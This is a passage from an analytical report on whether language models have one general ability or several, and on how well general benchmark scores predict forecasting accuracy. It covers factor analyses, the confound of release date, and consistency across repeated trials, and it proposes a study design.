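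Random noise also produces small factors, so analysts need a rule for which ones to keep. In parallel analysis, they generate random scores for the same number of models and benchmarks, and keep only the factors larger than those in the random data.

Factor analysis can find an ability only if several benchmarks depend on it. If a battery has only one forecasting test, anything specific to forecasting ends up in s, along with the noise. The analysis would then show no factor for judgment even if judgment were a distinct ability.

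### One dominant factor

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this method to a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026. The data covered 421 configurations (each is one model at one reasoning setting) and twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work or tasks with many steps, such as handling a bank's customers. The main results come from the 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks.

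The benchmarks had an average correlation of .79 with one another, and parallel analysis kept only one factor. To measure how dominant it was, Zhu also fitted three factors, and the first explained 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks shared. Models' scores on this factor rose with release date (R² = .505), so the date alone accounts for about half of the variance in what looks like general ability.

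Zhu then removed the linear trend with release date from every score, and the first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%. The drop was just under the 15 points that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a substantial date effect, and its margin of error runs from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When each base model counted only once, the drop was 24.1 points.

The economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own under the rule Zhu had chosen beforehand, but several factors still predicted them better than a single number did. Zhu left out one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from other information about the models:

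| Information used | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and size | 46% |
| Average score on the other eleven benchmarks | 77% |
| Three factors from the other eleven benchmarks | 81% |

Using three factors gave a small, clear improvement with the linear methods that predicted best, but it made predictions worse with methods based on decision trees. Three factors also improved the prediction of the eight other benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic tasks.

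None of the twelve benchmarks tests forecasting. The closest is AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test that deducts marks for made-up answers and so rewards a model for recognising the limits of its knowledge. After the date adjustment, this test loaded strongly on the same factor as the economic benchmarks (.69) and hardly at all on the academic knowledge factor (.12). This hints slightly that knowing one's limits differs from knowing facts. But the loadings are imprecise, and they come from the three-factor version, which parallel analysis did not support.

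Kearns's earlier thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025), found a similar pattern with model size instead of release date. Kearns analysed 4,395 models on 19 short tasks, such as spotting sarcasm and tracking shuffled objects. One factor accounted for 72% of the common variance, and models with more parameters tended to score higher on it (R² = .474). After Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from .64 to .48, so size explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains.

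Kearns goes further and argues that the dominant factor is mostly a stand-in for model size. In a statistical analysis that adjusted for size, three factors replaced it, explaining 41%, 36% and 14% of the common variance. However, a version that rescaled the scores in the same way without using size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The rescaling therefore seems to have broken up the dominant factor, and the size adjustment probably contributed little.

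Other studies disagree about the number of factors. Zhu cites one that found three factors among 29 models and another that found eight among 60. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to batteries that cover too few kinds of ability. The number also depends on the rule for deciding which factors to keep. A claim about how many abilities models have should therefore include the list of tests and the rule used.

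Benchmarks often come with little evidence of what they measure. Zhu cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks by Andrew Bean and colleagues, which found that only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity and 16% reported uncertainty or statistical tests when comparing models. A benchmark without such evidence may still be good, but a benchmark labelled "reasoning" doesn't necessarily test the kind of reasoning that forecasting requires.

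### Forecasting accuracy and general capability

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one general score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which puts models' capabilities and benchmarks' difficulties on a single scale, much as item response theory does for people and exam questions. The method assumes a single scale, so the index is not evidence that models have only one ability.

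Several studies have compared models' forecasting accuracy with general measures of capability. For models from 2024 and earlier, Karger and colleagues used training compute and scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two answers is better. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) and *Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) give more recent figures, based on questions about the strategy game Freeciv. Models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast events between 30 and 210 turns later. In the table, a positive correlation means that more capable models forecast better.

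| Forecasts | General measure | Models | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForecastBench, 2024 | Chatbot Arena score | 17 | .68 |
| ForecastBench, 2024 | Training compute (logarithm) | about 10 | .67 |
| ForecastBench, 2026 analysis | Epoch index | 23 | .68 |
| Freeciv, yes-or-no questions | Epoch index | 30 | .48 |
| Freeciv, quantities 30 turns ahead | Epoch index | 28 | .67 |
| Freeciv, quantities 210 turns ahead | Epoch index | 28 | −.42 |

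A correlation of .68 means that the Epoch index accounts for about 46% of the differences in accuracy on ForecastBench. With 23 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about .37 to .85.

Two forecasting tests correlate less with each other than either does with a general index, which suggests that forecasting is not a separate ability. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of .43 between the yes-or-no questions in Freeciv and the dataset questions in ForecastBench. General capability alone would produce a correlation of about .33, the product of the two tests' correlations with the general index (.48 and .68), which leaves little room for a forecasting skill that both tests share. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different sets of models. Accuracy in the game was also low. The best of nine models examined closely had a Brier score of 0.220, not much better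 than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%.

The negative correlation in the last row comes from questions that asked for quantiles. Merrill and colleagues scored the answers with a rule that in effect sums the Brier score over every possible threshold. More capable models recognised growth sooner and projected it further, so when the growth stopped, the values they gave only a 10% chance of being exceeded were often far too high. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices during the hyperinflation of the 1980s. It wrote that a currency reform could stabilise prices but followed the trend anyway, and its median estimate was about seven million times too high.

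The same pattern appeared in historical data on measles, COVID-19, house prices and hyperinflation, but not in artificial series that grew in a straight line before falling. The pattern also depended on the scoring rule. For four game quantities that often fell, the correlation with capability changed from −.51 to .50 when the researchers converted the forecasts to yes-or-no forecasts.

Whether these forecasts show bad judgment depends on what they are for. The more capable models were less likely to set their upper limits too low, which is an improvement in calibration, but some of their errors were enormous. A hospital deciding how many beds to prepare would care about the size of those errors. The general score would be a useful guide for someone who only needs to know whether cases will pass 1,000, since the size of the errors wouldn't matter to them.

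### Release date as a confound

Newer models score higher on general benchmarks and also forecast better. Bastani and colleagues estimated that models' Brier scores on ForecastBench improved by about 0.016 a year. Any test on which newer models do better will therefore tend to correlate with forecasting accuracy, even if it tests an unrelated skill, such as writing sonnets.

Suppose a test of some trait correlates .80 with forecasting accuracy, and both correlate .85 with release date. Among models released at the same time, the correlation between the test and accuracy would be

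(.80 − .85 × .85) / (1 − .85²) = .0775 / .2775 ≈ .28.

The test would go from explaining 64% of the differences in accuracy to explaining about 8%. The result is also very sensitive to how closely the two measures follow release date:

| Correlation of both measures with date | Correlation between them at a fixed date |
|---|---|
| .70 | .61 |
| .80 | .44 |
| .85 | .28 |
| .89 | .04 |

The correlations in the previous section are not adjusted for release date. If the Epoch index and ForecastBench accuracy both correlated with release date as strongly as Zhu's general factor did (about .71), their correlation of .68 would fall to about .35 among models of the same age.

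The problem also affects correlations between ordinary benchmarks. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of .73 between benchmarks, with .79 for pairs in the same category, such as two maths tests, and .68 for pairs in different categories. It warns that a wide range of model release dates raises these correlations. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and two models that far apart will rank the same way on almost any benchmark.

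Adjusting for release date can remove too much, because part of what newer models gained from better training may be better judgment. Which correlation to use depends on the decision. The correlation at a fixed date is more relevant to a company choosing between two models released in the same month, while the raw correlation is more relevant to a company deciding whether to replace a two-year-old model.

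### Why models are awkward test takers

Most statistical tests assume that the test takers are independent. In the restaurant example, a study of 421 model configurations is like testing 421 cooks who trained at a handful of schools, and many of them are the same cook given more or less time.

Merrill and colleagues tested 28 models from seven companies, but grouping close relatives together left only 16 release lineages. Two of the Mistral entries were the same model under different names, and GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano were three sizes of one release. The researchers repeated their analysis 10,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per lineage. The negative correlation at long range appeared every time and was typically stronger than in the full sample (a median of −.61). With one model per company it was −.54, but seven models are too few to rule out chance.

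Counting lineages can still overstate the amount of independent evidence, because companies train their models on much of the same internet text. Models from different companies may therefore make the same mistakes. If a wrong explanation of base rates is common online, ten models that repeat it provide little more evidence than one.

Developers can also train a model for a benchmark. Kearns describes models that have seen test questions during training and companies that report results selectively, including on Chatbot Arena, the source of one of the 2024 correlations with forecasting. Even without leaked questions, a developer can buy thousands of similar practice problems, which raises the score but may not improve the wider ability as much. If companies practise for all the popular benchmarks, the scores will rise together and produce a strong general factor, whether or not the abilities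 are related.

### Consistency across repeated trials

Benchmark scores usually report how often a model is right on a single try, which can conceal unreliable performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 136 groups of four similar easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the 544 questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when a group counted as passed only if the model got each of its four questions right on all four tries.

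The models got all sixteen answers in a group right more often than their single-try scores would suggest. If a model had an independent 97% chance of getting each answer right, it would pass only about 61% of the groups (.97¹⁶). The models' errors must therefore have been concentrated in certain questions, which they got wrong repeatedly, while they were almost perfect on the rest. Running a model several times and taking the most common answer corrects random slips but not these repeated mistakes.

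The exam exaggerates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. People answered only 91% of the original questions correctly, even though the researchers had dropped any question that fewer than three out of four people solved. The exam also contains little that resembles forecasting. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and no questions on probabilistic reasoning passed the quality checks.

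Forecasting needs its own measure of consistency. If a model's answers to the same question vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, its expected Brier score will be 0.1² = 0.01 worse than that of a model that always gives the average of those answers. This is close to the gap between some of the leading models on Bench to the Future 2. Averaging ten forecasts would remove nine-tenths of the penalty. In the study by Yuan, Alur and colleagues, averaging ten forecasts improved the Brier score by about 0.010, roughly as expected if the forecasts varied this much.

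Two models could be equally accurate on one try even though one is well informed but erratic and the other is steady but less informed. The first is the better choice for a user who can run the model ten times.

### When a general score might be enough

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

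In a deep world, a general score should predict forecasting accuracy even if nobody has trained the model to forecast. In a contingent world, it would predict accuracy only while developers kept working on forecasting along with everything else. A company that stopped could release a model with an excellent general score and poor judgment.

Some evidence favours relying on the general score. It predicts most benchmarks well and correlates substantially with ForecastBench. Tests of fluid intelligence also predicted people's forecasting skill better than any other single test in the Good Judgment Project, although they left most of the differences in accuracy unexplained. A small, noisy test of judgment could easily be a worse measure of it than an index built from dozens of benchmarks.

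But Epoch AI also found a weaker second dimension, on which models that do well at multi-step computer tasks tend to do worse at vision and advanced maths. Several Claude models were at one end and several OpenAI models at the other. The dimension was only borderline significant, but it fits the common belief about Anthropic's priorities. Epoch AI treats it as modest evidence for the contingent world. Even if it is real, it doesn't show whether judgment varies separately from general capability.

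The best reason to doubt the general score is that buyers usually choose among the strongest models, whose scores are close together. If their scores are half as spread out as those of the 23 models in the ForecastBench comparison, the correlation falls from .68 to about .42 under the formula for range restriction. Differences that hardly matter across the whole range of models could then determine which of the top models is the best forecaster. On Bench to the Future 2, for example, whether Claude Opus 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked higher depended on whether they did their own research.

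For now, a general benchmark score is a reasonable way to rule out weak forecasters, but it helps much less in choosing between two leading models.

### A study that could settle the question

Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual that they can't have seen in training, and checking whether the scores correlate with general capability. A study of judgment could do this with new problems testing the skills that predict accuracy in people, such as Bayesian updating, recognising relevant base rates and combining conditional probabilities. Researchers would need several tasks for each skill so that factor analysis could detect it, and would need to keep the problems private until they had tested every model. Each model should answer every problem several times and in several wordings.

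The sample should include one model from each release lineage, all with the same instructions and similar settings. With 30 lineages, the correlation between the trait and accuracy, after adjusting for general score and date, would have to exceed about .37 to be distinguishable from zero. Detecting a true correlation of .28, as in the example above, would require about 100 lineages. That many may not exist at any one time, but researchers could add new models over several years and compare each with others released at about the same time.

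The models would then forecast events whose outcomes nobody yet knows, using the same fixed evidence and no market prices. The questions should cover near and distant events. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions resolved so far are mostly short-term ones generated from datasets. The test should also ask for quantities, scored over the full range of possible outcomes, since yes-or-no questions did not reveal the errors that Merrill and colleagues found. Business outcomes would broaden the test. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), for instance, had models predict how much money new ventures would raise.

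Once the outcomes are known, the researchers would predict accuracy from the general score and release date, then add the trait scores and measure how much the predictions improve. Even a good trait test might add little. Suppose it correlates .70 with accuracy, the general score correlates .68 with accuracy, and the two correlate .75 with each other. Leaving release date aside, the general score alone would explain 46% of the differences in accuracy, and adding the trait test would raise this to 54%. The researchers should check the improvement on lineages they did not use to fit the weights.

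Zhu recommends testing any new benchmark as the leaderboard study did, by checking whether it measures a separate factor and whether it improves prediction. Zhu adds that a benchmark for an ability the battery doesn't yet cover needs an outside standard, which forecasting outcomes would provide.

The general score must exclude forecasting tests, or it would contain part of the outcome. It must also be reliable and cover a wide range of abilities. Otherwise the trait test could seem to add predictive power by measuring general ability that the score missed, as in the studies of rational thinking in people.

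Once the researchers published the problems, developers could train on them, so a positive result might not hold for later models. Checking whether it does would require new problems and a new comparison.
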